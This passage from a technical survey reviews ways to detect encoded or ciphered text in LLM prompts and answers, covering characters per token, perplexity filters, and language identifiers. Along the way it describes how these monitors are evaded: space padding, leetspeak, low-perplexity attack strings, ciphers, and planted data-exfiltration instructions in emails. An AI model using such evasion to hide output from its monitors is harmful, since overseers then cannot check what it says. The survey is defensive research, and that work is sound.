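where the sum runs over the tokens t. It came out at 1 for the English prompts and all five encodings, and above 1 for Chinese and Arabic. A detector can compute this ratio first, exempt texts that score above 1, and apply the characters-per-token threshold to the rest. Zychlinski and Kainan show the separation in a plot but give no accuracy for the combined rule.

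The repair sorts texts by script and exempts those in scripts it recognises, so reversed Chinese or letter-shifted Arabic would pass along with ordinary Chinese and Arabic. The researchers left these cases out because they found no solid evidence that such attacks work. Base64 made from Chinese text is still detectable because it contains no Chinese characters.

Applied literally, the rule would also exempt an entire Base64 answer that contained one emoji, because GPT-2's tokenizer splits most emoji into several tokens, which would push the ratio above 1. A detector would need to allow a margin or compute the ratio separately for each passage.

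### Comparison with perplexity

Zychlinski and Kainan also compared the method with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a reference model. With three small models of 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the perplexities of original and encoded prompts overlapped. Perplexity separated the two groups clearly only when combined with characters per token. The researchers show this in plots without accuracy figures. Larger reference models might have done better.

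Characters per token also takes far less computation to measure, because a model has to tokenize its input anyway. For outputs, a detector should retokenize the finished text, since a model can write a word as several short tokens even when its vocabulary has a longer token for it.

### What the study did not test

The study includes no model outputs, which contain more headings, lists, code and tables than typical prompts do. Code is a likely source of false alarms. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of malicious software packages, reports that the seven-character name "_0x50e6", typical of obfuscated code, takes six tokens, while "Hello World" takes two. Web developers often shrink their code for speed, which also replaces readable names with short ones.

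Tables of numbers score even lower. GPT-4o's tokenizer puts at most three digits in a token and usually gives the space between two numbers its own token, so a row of three-digit numbers scores about 2 characters per token, the same as the King passage in cipher. Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so the same row would score close to 1.

Zychlinski and Kainan also didn't test other languages written in the Latin alphabet. A tokenizer splits text into shorter tokens when the language was scarce in its training text, and the GPT-2 repair isn't designed to help with scarce languages that use the same script as English.

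The study also tested only the five schemes used to set the thresholds. Its version of leetspeak is extreme, since it replaces every occurrence of nine letters that together make up more than half of the letters in English text. Someone who changes one letter in every third word leaves most tokens intact.

### Secret scanners and training data

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in published code, and scanners search for them. Rice's *Rare Not Random* tested characters per token, which it calls "token efficiency", as a way to detect these secrets. The test used labelled strings from real code, so the method only had to decide whether each string was a secret. A cutoff of 2.5 caught 98.6% of the secrets, and 57.3% of the strings it flagged were secrets. An entropy cutoff of 3.5 caught 70.4%, and 21.1% of the strings it flagged were secrets.

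This is better evidence on unfamiliar strings than the five encodings provide, because the secrets weren't all generated by one known rule. The low precision also matters, because the harmless candidates were mostly odd strings from code, which the prompt study lacked. Ignoring strings with more than one word of four or more letters raised precision to 80.4% and lowered the share of secrets caught to 95.8%. The method still misses passwords made of ordinary words, such as "password123". Rice's later scanner lowers the cutoff to 2.1 for strings under 12 characters that contain a short word, which suggests that one threshold doesn't suit every length.

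Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM used the inverse ratio, tokens per character, to clean English web text for training models (*GneissWeb*, 2025). They noticed that some low-quality documents had similar lengths but very different token counts, and that low-quality documents clustered at both ends of the ratio's range, so their filter has a lower and an upper limit. The typical ratio also varied by subject, so they set looser limits for science, education, technology and medicine. An output filter with one threshold for all subjects would probably produce more false alarms on technical answers.

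An upper limit would also help against padding. Many tokenizers have single tokens for long runs of spaces, so spaces add many characters but few tokens. If one token holds 64 spaces, adding 270 spaces to the enciphered King passage raises its score from 2.1 to 2.95, just over the threshold. Collapsing repeated spaces before counting prevents this.

### Single-character and rare tokens

A detector can also measure the share of tokens that are only one character long. Padding barely affects this share because it adds few tokens. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a 21-character piece of a random-looking key takes 17 tokens, 14 of them single characters. In the English version of the University of New Mexico sentence, "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please", three of the 13 tokens are single characters ("I", the comma and the full stop). The signal should be weaker for a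 Caesar shift, where the average token has about two characters.

Entropy can also be computed over tokens, but it can be lower for random-looking strings than for other text. Chen and colleagues studied 102 such strings that a small language model had memorised. As a group, the strings had higher character entropy than other text (6.09 bits against 4.74) but lower token entropy (8.08 against 11.18). Part of the gap in token entropy comes from the size of the groups, since the strings used about 1,000 different tokens and the other text about 48,000. Even so, a detector that flags only high token entropy could miss these strings.

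They also measured how far the token frequencies in these strings were from those in ordinary code, and found a relative entropy of 2.67. Ladisa and colleagues used the same measure for letters. This figure compares two collections, and a single answer is much harder to judge because it is too small a sample of the vocabulary. Letter triples in a short text have the same problem.

Chen and colleagues suggest finding the tokens that occur mainly in gibberish by comparing a vocabulary built from code with one built from secrets. They want to remove these tokens from models so that they memorise fewer secrets, but a detector could count the tokens instead. Such a list could easily include tokens that also have ordinary uses, as both of their examples do. "aksi" is Indonesian for "action", and a pair of vertical bars means "or" in many programming languages.

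## Perplexity under a reference model

Characters per token measures whether a text breaks into familiar pieces, but not whether those pieces belong next to each other. A jumble of common words, such as "window the of sudden purple is", gets a normal score. Perplexity does capture this, because it measures how well a reference model predicts each token from the ones before it. The reference model can be different from the model that wrote the text.

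### Calculating perplexity

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score a finished text, a program runs the reference model over it and records the probability of each token that actually came next. The perplexity of n tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

where p is the probability of each token, log is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all n tokens. The quantity −log p is the token's surprise. It is 0 for a token that the model was certain of and grows as the probability falls.

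If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05, their surprises are 1.61, 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. The average is 1.90, so the perplexity is exp(1.90), or about 6.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. Four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each have a perplexity of 1,000. Some papers instead report the average surprise, also called log perplexity, which is 6.9 for a perplexity of 1,000.

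A single unlikely token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd", which has a one-letter typo. In a long answer, averaging over many tokens would reduce the typo's effect, but it could also hide a short encoded passage.

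Perplexity is also based on the average surprise per token, which makes ciphertext harder to detect because it splits into more tokens than plain text. The King passage from the tokenizer study has 128 tokens in English and 294 after a Caesar shift. If both versions had a perplexity of 30, or 3.4 nats of surprise per token, the total surprise would be about 435 nats for the English and 1,000 for the cipher. The cipher would be more than twice as unpredictable over the same 613 characters. This probably helps explain why Zychlinski and Kainan could not separate encoded prompts by perplexity alone but could once they added characters per token.

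### Choosing the reference model

A small model trained almost entirely on English, such as GPT-2, gives low probabilities to Base64, but also to Vietnamese, Chinese and any other language that is rare in its training data. A filter based on the model's perplexity scores would therefore flag ordinary answers in those languages along with encoded ones.

A larger multilingual model fixes that problem but creates another, because a model with enough training data has also learned common encodings. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested whether five models could decrypt text without being told the cipher. The strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, exactly recovered 99% of the harmless texts in a Caesar cipher and 95% of those in Morse code. A model that can decode a text while reading it can also predict what comes next. After the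 enciphered form of "the meeting starts at", it could give "qrrq" about the same probability as it would give "noon" in plain English.

If a model could read the Caesar cipher perfectly, the enciphered King passage would have a lower perplexity than the original. The total surprise would be the same for both versions, because each plain text has exactly one enciphered form. If the English version had a perplexity of 30, its total surprise of 435 would be spread over 294 tokens in the cipher, giving a perplexity of about 4.4. No real model reads ciphers perfectly, and any model would first have to work out the shift, but better models move the score in this direction.

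The best reference model would therefore know many human languages and no encodings. The strongest available model does not meet this requirement. One option is to train a small model on suitable text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which is about stopping stolen model weights from leaving a data centre inside chat messages, describes a reference model trained on ordinary message traffic. Such a model learns whatever is in the traffic, including any Base64 that users regularly ask for.

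An n-gram model is another option and needs much less compute. It estimates a token's probability from counts of short sequences. If "thank" occurs 1,000 times in a collection and "you" follows it 800 times, a bigram model, which uses pairs, gives "you" a probability of 0.8 after "thank". This works like the table of letter pairs, with tokens in place of letters.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a bigram model from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. They added one to each count so that a pair missing from the data would not get a probability of zero. Scoring a text takes only table lookups and no GPU memory. A reviewer can also see which pair of tokens caused a high score, which is hard with a neural network.

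Their filter scores every run of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, and flags a prompt if any run exceeds a perplexity of 38,276. They chose this threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, and about the same share of prompts passed in a separate collection of everyday instructions. This threshold is on a very different scale from a threshold of 1,000. Their tokenizer, Llama 2's, has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. Some ordinary runs of text score higher than that under a bigram model because when a rare pair begins with a very common token, the second token's estimated probability is tiny.

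Boreiko and colleagues designed the filter to detect gibberish attack strings and did not test it on encodings. Their collection includes code, and published code contains Base64, so some Base64 fragments probably appear in it more often than fragments of a Caesar-shifted sentence. A bigram model can't decode anything, though, which is an advantage here over a large neural model.

### When low perplexity is the warning sign

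Binary digits are easy to predict. If a tokenizer gives each digit its own token, a model that has inferred that only 0 and 1 occur can reach a perplexity of 2 by giving them equal probability. With three digits per token there are eight possibilities, so equal probabilities give a perplexity of 8. English prose usually has a higher perplexity than either. Even lower perplexities are possible for binary, since every lower-case letter starts with 011 in 8-bit binary. Repeated text is even more predictable.

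Maskey and colleagues ran a test that fits this reasoning. They put a GPT-2 perplexity filter in front of GPT-4o and set its threshold at the highest perplexity they saw among legitimate requests for decryption. They didn't report how many texts the filter stopped, but they did report how often GPT-4o decrypted a text exactly, with and without the filter:

| Cipher | Harmless texts, no filter | Harmless texts, filter | Harmful requests, no filter | Harmful requests, filter |
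|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 90% | 10% | 76% | 6% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 17% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Morse | 86% | 90% | 86% | 86% |

All of these texts were inputs to GPT-4o, not its outputs. The filter evidently stopped most of the Caesar texts, harmless and harmful alike, but hardly any of the Morse. Morse uses only a handful of symbols, so GPT-2 could probably predict the next one easily. The Atbash figures are less informative because GPT-4o was poor at that cipher even without the filter. The researchers also tried Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a group of five As and Bs, but GPT-4o could not read it even without the filter.

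A detector can flag perplexities that are too low as well as those that are too high. Research on out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise data unlike a model's training data, supplies a theory for doing this. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, yet it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because the many sequences with around ten tails together account for most of the probability. Anyone who sees 100 heads in a row has good reason to suspect a different coin, even though no other sequence is more probable.

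*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) applied this reasoning to models that generate images. Earlier work had found that a model trained on photographs of things like frogs and ships gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave its highest probability to an entirely black image, though it never generated one. A filter that flags only improbable images would miss both the house numbers and the black image.

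Their test uses the typical set, which contains the sequences whose average surprise is close to the expected value H:

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) Σ log p ≤ H + ε

For text, the middle term is the logarithm of the perplexity, so the test accepts a band of perplexities and flags any text outside it. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H from the average surprise of the training data. To set ε, they draw many random batches from ordinary data that the model did not train on, measure how far each batch's average surprise is from H, and choose a distance that nearly all the batches stay within.

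Suppose ordinary text answers have an average surprise of 3.0 nats, or a perplexity of about 20, and 99% of them are within 1.2 nats of that average (these numbers are invented). The band then covers perplexities from about 6 to 67. Binary with a perplexity of 2 and a cipher with a perplexity of 200 fall outside it, but the cipher in the earlier example, with a perplexity of 30, falls inside.

The theory is less well supported for a single answer than for a batch of images. In the experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the type of model. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet made the idea work on single samples of general data. The many tokens in a long answer can serve as a batch, but each token depends on the ones before it, and the simple form of the theory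 assumes independent samples.

A lower limit also causes false alarms. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of ordinary reference passages under Llama-2-7B. On a set of financial questions, flagging low scores would have removed the most reliable legitimate passages. Famous speeches and standard software licences are also likely to score very low because a reference model may have memorised them. In the same paper, the 495 passages for a set of general questions averaged 29.0, with a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few passages must have scored in the hundreds or higher. The average minus one standard deviation is negative, which perplexity can't be, so a detector should set its limits from percentiles or use log perplexity.

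### The first perplexity filters

Perplexity filters for chatbots appeared in 2023, shortly after researchers published an automatic method for finding strings that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made a model more likely to answer it. The filters were meant to catch these strings, not encoded text. The strings looked like gibberish, usually a run of unrelated words and punctuation marks, so a perplexity threshold was an obvious thing to try.

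Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used an openly available model to measure the perplexity of requests with and without attack strings. Nearly 90% of the requests with an attack string had a perplexity above 1,000.

Days later, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured how such a filter affects users who aren't attacking the model. They used five chat models of about seven billion parameters, each scoring its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests in plain English, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. A second version of the filter divided the prompt into runs of ten tokens and flagged it if any run scored too high. The second version caught every attack string,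 while the first caught all of them on four models and missed 1% on the fifth.

They then ran both versions on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions with no attack in them. The shares that the filters flagged were:

| Model | Whole prompt | Runs of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
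| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues rounded this to about one in ten and called dropping that many harmless requests "untenable". They still thought the filter could help choose which prompts should go through further defences, or help identify malicious users as part of a wider effort.

Every row used the same prompts, so the fourfold spread in the first column comes from the reference models and the thresholds derived from them. The thresholds also partly explain the high averages. They were fitted to AdvBench requests, which are mostly short, simple sentences, so an ordinary instruction that contains a list or code can easily exceed them.

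The near-perfect detection doesn't carry over to encodings. The attack strings consisted largely of tokens that are fairly common individually but make no sense together, which raises perplexity without changing characters per token. Morse code has very short tokens in a predictable order, which lowers characters per token and keeps perplexity low.

### Later tests on emails and fluent attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of a perplexity filter on emails that a Gemini model had retrieved for a user. Some of the emails contained planted instructions to send the user's private data to an attacker. The team chose a false-alarm rate, then set the filter's threshold to match it on a collection of harmless emails.

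The filter did well against emails with planted text that looked like gibberish. It caught 75% of them with no false alarms in tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% with a false-alarm rate of 1% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the attackers developed their text on a different model and then tried it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter caught 90% with a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. Scoring runs of 20 tokens gave the best trade-off between detection and false alarms. The filter performed poorly against planted instructions in readable English.

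These false-alarm rates are far below those of Jain and colleagues, and much of the difference comes from the choice of ordinary text. A threshold fitted to harmless emails should produce few alarms on harmless emails. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that there may be no single threshold or window length that suits every subject. The filter would be much harder to use on an assistant that writes programs than on an inbox.

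*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) audits a perplexity filter on readable attacks. The researchers collected 100 prompts, mostly from public forums and code repositories, that try to get harmful answers through role-play, invented characters or hypothetical stories. They ran the prompts against six open models and applied the filter at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the attack succeeded. The researchers point out that Alon and Kamfonas had already said their own method fails on prompts written by people.

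The zero detections in 3,000 records are weaker evidence than that number suggests, because the records reuse the same 100 prompts, and a prompt's perplexity under a fixed reference model doesn't change with the model under attack. The paper also describes the filter as a "token-ratio detector" with thresholds from 2 to 10. These are unlikely to be raw perplexities, since ordinary English often scores above 10 and the filter would have flagged prompts constantly. The audit included no harmless prompts for this filter, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Its main finding is still what one would expect, because the prompts were fluent English and perplexity measures fluency.

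*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared language-model probabilities with a classifier's confidence for detecting out-of-distribution text, using 14 pairs of English datasets. The language-model probabilities were consistently better when the two datasets differed in background, such as style or source, and worse when they differed in meaning. Base64 is an extreme change of background, but an agreed code word changes only the meaning, so perplexity should be a poor test for code words.

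An attacker can also keep a text's perplexity low. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that one kind of automated attack passed the perplexity filter they built. Jain and colleagues had been fairly hopeful about defending against such attacks, because those available in 2023 became much less effective when they also had to keep perplexity low. Boreiko and colleagues tested stronger attacks and found that their bigram filter reduced the best attack's average success rate across ten models only from 89% to 82%.

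### Scoring answers instead of prompts

The filters in the 2023 studies, the Gemini tests and the 2026 audit all scored inputs. A few other studies have scored model outputs, but none looked at encoded answers.

A model's own perplexity can fail to reveal that its answer is encoded, because the model picked each token for its high probability. If a user asks for a reply in Base64, the model assigns high probability to Base64 text, so its perplexity for the reply will be low. Scoring with the same model does have a practical advantage. Shi and colleagues note that, for prompts, a careful implementation may need no extra computation, since the model calculates these probabilities anyway. Maskey and colleagues ran into a related effect with prompts. Worked examples of ciphers could substantially change a prompt's perplexity, so they removed the examples before scoring it.

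*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found a similar problem in summarisation. The researchers trained a model to summarise news articles from one source, then gave it forum posts, dialogues and articles from other news sources. They scored each output by its perplexity under the same model, given the input. The scores for familiar and unfamiliar material overlapped heavily, and outputs for one of the other news sources scored lower than outputs for the source used in training. An output filter should therefore use a separate reference model and show it only the answer. A content filter, by contrast, judges harm better when it sees both the request and the answer.

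*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied a perplexity filter to answers that had been manipulated to get higher marks from an automated judge. The filter scored runs of ten tokens, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of the answers from an unmanipulated model. A 5% false-positive limit is reasonable for comparing attacks in a laboratory, but much too high for a filter in everyday use.

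Perplexity limits may be easier to set for ordinary model prose than for human writing. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) scored human and machine-written texts with a small reference model and found that the perplexities of the machine-written texts were more tightly clustered. The passages in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* show a similar contrast. The perplexities of ordinary passages for general questions had a standard deviation of 101.1, while those of misleading passages generated with language models had a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1. A two-sided test could use a much narrower band for such text, though answers containing code or tables would widen it again.

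Luminol-AIDetect includes something close to a two-sided test. It scores a text before and after shuffling its sentences, combines the two perplexities in several ways, and compares the results with distributions fitted to human and machine-written texts from the same subject area. It drops any result that is very unlikely under both distributions, and if it drops them all, it leaves the text unclassified. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest that this can happen when a text is very repetitive, very short or a mixture of subjects. An encoded answer might be rejected too, but they set the cutoff to reject about 1% of ordinary values and tested the method on authorship, so their results don't show how many encoded answers the rule would catch.

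## Language identification and script checks

A perplexity filter needs limits that suit every language its users write in. A language identifier avoids this problem by picking a text's most likely language from a fixed list. Companies use language identifiers to sort web pages and choose translation systems. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers also use them to check that a model answered in the requested language. An answer that fails this check might be encoded.

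The accuracy studies cover web pages, tweets, translated sentences and artificially altered text, not model outputs. They include no Base64, hexadecimal or letter ciphers, so any prediction of how identifiers would label these is partly guesswork.

### From letter sequences to a probability

Most language identifiers use character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, such as the letter pairs and triples in the frequency tests. An identifier learns from labelled text in each language that "ing" suggests English, for example, and "sch" suggests German.

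Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, describe two ways of turning n-grams into probabilities. A generative identifier keeps a separate model of each language ℓ and calculates p(s | ℓ), the probability that this model would produce the text s. If the identifier treats all languages as equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(ℓ | s) = p(s | ℓ) / Σ p(s | ℓ′)

where the sum runs over every language on the list. A discriminative identifier learns a score f(s, ℓ) for each language directly and converts the scores in a similar way:

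p(ℓ | s) = exp f(s, ℓ) / Σ exp f(s, ℓ′)

The widely used program fastText is a discriminative classifier. It averages learned vectors for the words and n-grams in a text and uses the average to score each language.

In both formulas the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the text is. Suppose a generative identifier knows three languages and scores two texts of the same length, with these invented values of log p(s | ℓ):

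| Text | English | Dutch | Ilocano | Label | Probability of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | −60 | −75 | −90 | English | over 99.9% |
| Encoded English | −210 | −214 | −207 | Ilocano | 95% |

The encoded text is extremely unlikely in all three languages, but the identifier assigns a 95% probability to Ilocano, a language of the Philippines. The identifier divides each language's likelihood by the sum of all three, which keeps the comparison between languages but discards how badly the text fits all of them.

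A language identifier can become more confident in a wrong answer as the ciphertext gets longer. If ciphertext fits one of two languages better by only 0.1 nats per token, the gap after 100 tokens is 10 nats, and a generative identifier gives the wrong answer a probability above 99.99%. fastText averages over the text, so its confidence doesn't build up this way.

A generative identifier could avoid the problem by reporting the score it had before the division. UniLID, built by Meister and colleagues, has a table of token probabilities for each language and finds the most probable way to split the text under each table. A detector could flag any text whose score per token is low in every language. This would be a multilingual perplexity test that needs little compute, though Meister and colleagues didn't try it.

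### What an encoded answer might look like

An answer may be encoded if a language identifier classifies it with low confidence, assigns it a language that nobody in the conversation has used, or gives different labels to neighbouring passages.

How a language identifier responds to encoded text depends partly on how the software cleans the text first. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) lowercased text and removed digits and symbols, because this made identifiers more reliable on messy input. The same cleaning would leave nothing of the binary version of "the meeting starts at noon". The hexadecimal version would shrink from 52 characters to "deeffe", and the Base64 version would become "dghliglzxrpbmcgcrhcnrzigfigvb", which the identifier would have to assign to a language. A detector should therefore also record how much text the cleaning removed. Losing most of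 the text suggests binary or hexadecimal, although a table of numbers loses just as much.

### Noise sorted into rare languages

The best evidence on what a forced choice does to text that isn't language comes from a Google project to collect web text in 1,000 languages. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, trained n-gram identifiers on up to 1,629 languages. On test sentences held back from training, the largest one had an average F1 of 90.4% and a median of 97.9%. (F1 combines precision with the share of a language's texts that the identifier finds, and reaches 100% only if both are perfect.)

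The team then ran a 224-language version, with a median F1 of 96.8%, on about 100 billion web documents. They labelled every sentence, took the most common label as the document's language, and kept only the sentences that matched it. Even after this filtering, the collections for most languages were unusable. Fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, judged samples of 100 to 1,000 sentences from 17 of the collections. In the median collection, about 5% of the sentences were in the right language.

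The language identifier mislabelled a different kind of junk text as each rare language. Most of the "Ilocano" was garbled JavaScript, and most of the "Varhadi" came from badly encoded PDF files. The "Dimli" was mainly invalid HTML, and the "Fula" contained many web addresses. Half of the "Oromo" consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "ess" and "essa" are among the most common n-grams in Oromo.

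Part of the gap between 5% and the test scores comes from the scarcity of these languages on the web, since even a tiny error rate on English mislabels more text than the rare language has. But scarcity doesn't explain why JavaScript gets labeled Ilocano rather than English. One cause is that Caswell and colleagues trained the identifier on the same amount of text in every language so that it wouldn't miss the rare ones, which also made a rare label as easy to assign as English.

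Using realistic frequencies has the opposite drawback of favoring common languages too heavily. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez et al., 2026) gives an example in which English makes up 40% of all text and a rare language one millionth. A text that is a hundred times likelier under the rare language's model still gets the label English, because English is 4,000 times more probable after weighting by frequency.

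Meister and colleagues found another cause in their own identifier. When a language has little training text, its estimated token probabilities stay close to their starting values, so the model gives moderate probability to almost any text. In one test, 1,084 poorly estimated languages accounted for 3.8% of the lines but 32.5% of the wrong labels. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, call this the "trash bin" phenomenon. In a large web collection, the trash bin was Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy.

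A detector could use this flaw by flagging an answer labelled Ilocano in an English conversation. But people do write Ilocano, and they also write languages that aren't on the list. When Dent and colleagues gave Google Translate a Louisiana Creole sentence meaning "I just made this example to show why it does not work", it identified the sentence as Bambara, a West African language.

Dent and colleagues want language identifiers to use context, such as where a text was posted, to decide which languages are plausible. This would help speakers of small languages, and a chatbot has plenty of context. But it would make encoded output harder to detect, because an identifier limited to English and Spanish will label ciphertext as one of the two.

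### Checking the label against a word list

Caswell and colleagues got much cleaner text by looking at whole words. One filter deletes a sentence if fewer than 20% of its words are on a list of known words in the language that the identifier chose. They also trained a larger neural identifier partly on the noisy web text itself. The table gives the share of sentences that human judges found to be in the right language:

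| Label | Noise found under it | No filter | Word list | Neural identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | Text in non-standard fonts | 2.1% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
| Chechen | Russian with spaces between letters | 24% | 84% | 98% |
| Cherokee | English in decorative letters | 16% | 95% | 47% |
| Oromo | English sentences about essays | 5% | 78% | 33% |
| Zhuang | German with invisible hyphens | 1% | 59% | 15% |
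| Median of all languages judged | | 5.5% | 52.5% | 71.2% |

The word lists did worst where a rare language shares much of its vocabulary with a common one, as with Swiss German, which stayed at 2%. This hardly matters for detecting encoded text, since ciphertext doesn't share vocabulary with any language. The filter kept a median of 98.5% of clean test sentences.

The same check should catch most Caesar-shifted and reversed answers, whatever language they are labeled as, because few of their words are on any list. The reversed meeting sentence would barely pass, because "noon" is the same backwards and one word in five is exactly 20%. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a detector would have to split the text into words before looking them up.

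### Altered spelling and changed scripts

Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, tested four common language identifiers (fastText, OpenLID, GlotLID and Google's GCLD3) on text that a program had altered. Each identifier always gives exactly one label. Before the changes, all four identified the language of the sentences almost perfectly.

Putting spaces between the letters of English sentences reduced F1 to 0.12 for fastText and to 0 for the other three identifiers. All four kept an F1 above 0.70 on leetspeak. Most also handled look-alike Cyrillic and Greek letters, scoring above 0.9 on Czech and Slovak, although OpenLID fell to 0.54 on English.

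An F1 of 0 is useful for detection, because a wrong label raises the alarm. Caswell and colleagues had already found spaced-out English labelled as Sepedi, a South African language. High scores on leetspeak are a problem. The identifiers usually still recognise text like "t34 4t f0ur" as English, so a check for an unexpected language would miss most of it. Tichý and Libovický report only the labels, so their results don't show whether the identifiers' confidence fell.

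FastText, OpenLID and GlotLID scored 0 on Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian text converted from Cyrillic into Latin letters. GCLD3 did better on the converted Russian (0.76) and Bulgarian (0.68) but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. All four scored 0 on Kazakh in Arabic script, which has well-established spelling rules.

Many people whose language uses another script type it in Latin letters in chat messages, and a model will often reply the same way. A language identifier can therefore fail to recognise an ordinary Russian answer written in Latin letters, even though it may accept deliberately disguised English.

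### Web text, tweets and mixed languages

Identifiers also score lower on unaltered web text than on standard tests. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked more than 80 volunteers, mostly language researchers, to label web text in languages they knew, which produced 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties. GlotLID's average F1 on these lines was 68.6% over the languages it covers, compared with 96.5% on a standard set of professionally translated sentences. The best of eight identifiers, Google's older CLD2, reached 79.3% but covers fewer languages. The researchers had used existing identifiers to find text for the volunteers, so text that no identifier recognises is probably under-represented.

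General-purpose language models were no better at identifying languages than GlotLID, a dedicated classifier. On a sample from several test sets in 76 widely supported languages, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, had an F1 of 91.8%, and GlotLID had 93.5%. Across 1,351 languages, GPT-5 had 70.3% and GlotLID had 90.0%.

These averages give every language the same weight, so they look worse than what a typical user experiences. Many of the errors are also confusions between closely related languages. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a huge web collection that native or fluent speakers checked. They found that at most about 1% of the documents labelled English, French or German were in another language. For Bosnian the figure was between 66% and 75%, mostly because the text was Serbian. A detector can avoid false alarms from such confusions by treating Bosnian, Croatian and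 Serbian as one language.

Language identifiers are less accurate on informal writing. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) found in *DIVERS-Bench* that GlotLID's F1 fell from 93.3% on translated sentences to 71.8% on tweets, while the F1 of ConLID, a newer identifier, fell from 94.1% to 59.2%. The tweets were in only eight languages, so rare languages can't explain the drop.

The survey *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) notes that most methods assume that a text has one language, so mixed-language text causes trouble. Ojo and colleagues took sentences that switch between two languages and checked whether an identifier's top two labels were the right pair. The best result was 16%, for OpenLID on Basque and Spanish, and most were close to zero. The identifiers found one of the two languages about half the time.

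A detector that flagged every text whose passages got different language labels would flag a large share of ordinary documents. Oepen and colleagues labelled the segments of each web document separately and found that, on average across languages, only 71.5% matched the language of the whole document. Many segments were very short (13.1% had fewer than three tokens), and headings or names give a language identifier little evidence.

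MixLID labels each token individually, choosing among 111 combinations of language and script, with separate labels for numbers, punctuation and symbols. Hong and colleagues report that it labelled 93.2% of tokens correctly on mixed-language text in 11 language pairs, against 71.6% for the next best system. An unencoded answer in Spanish and English should therefore be labelled as runs of two languages, while Base64 might get scattered labels from many languages. Nobody has tested this, and MixLID still has to assign a language to any ciphertext made of letters.

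### Letting the identifier decline to answer

The simplest way to avoid a forced choice is to require a minimum confidence. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) returns "undetermined" when the highest probability is below a threshold θ, and the top language otherwise. On the translated sentences, raising θ from 0 to 0.5 cut the average rate at which text from other languages was mislabelled as a given language from 0.42% to 0.13%. It also lowered the F1 from 91.7% to 88.7%, since some correct labels became "undetermined" too. The researchers didn't use a threshold of 0.7 for fastText-type identifiers because it rejected too much text.

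A confidence threshold works well when a text is unlike the identifier's training data. GlotLID was not trained on Cherokee in the Cherokee script, so it spread its probability almost evenly over several languages with other scripts when given such sentences. Without a threshold, it labelled many of these sentences Mandarin. Base64 is less likely to produce such an even spread, because it uses Latin letters and many of its n-grams also occur in real languages.

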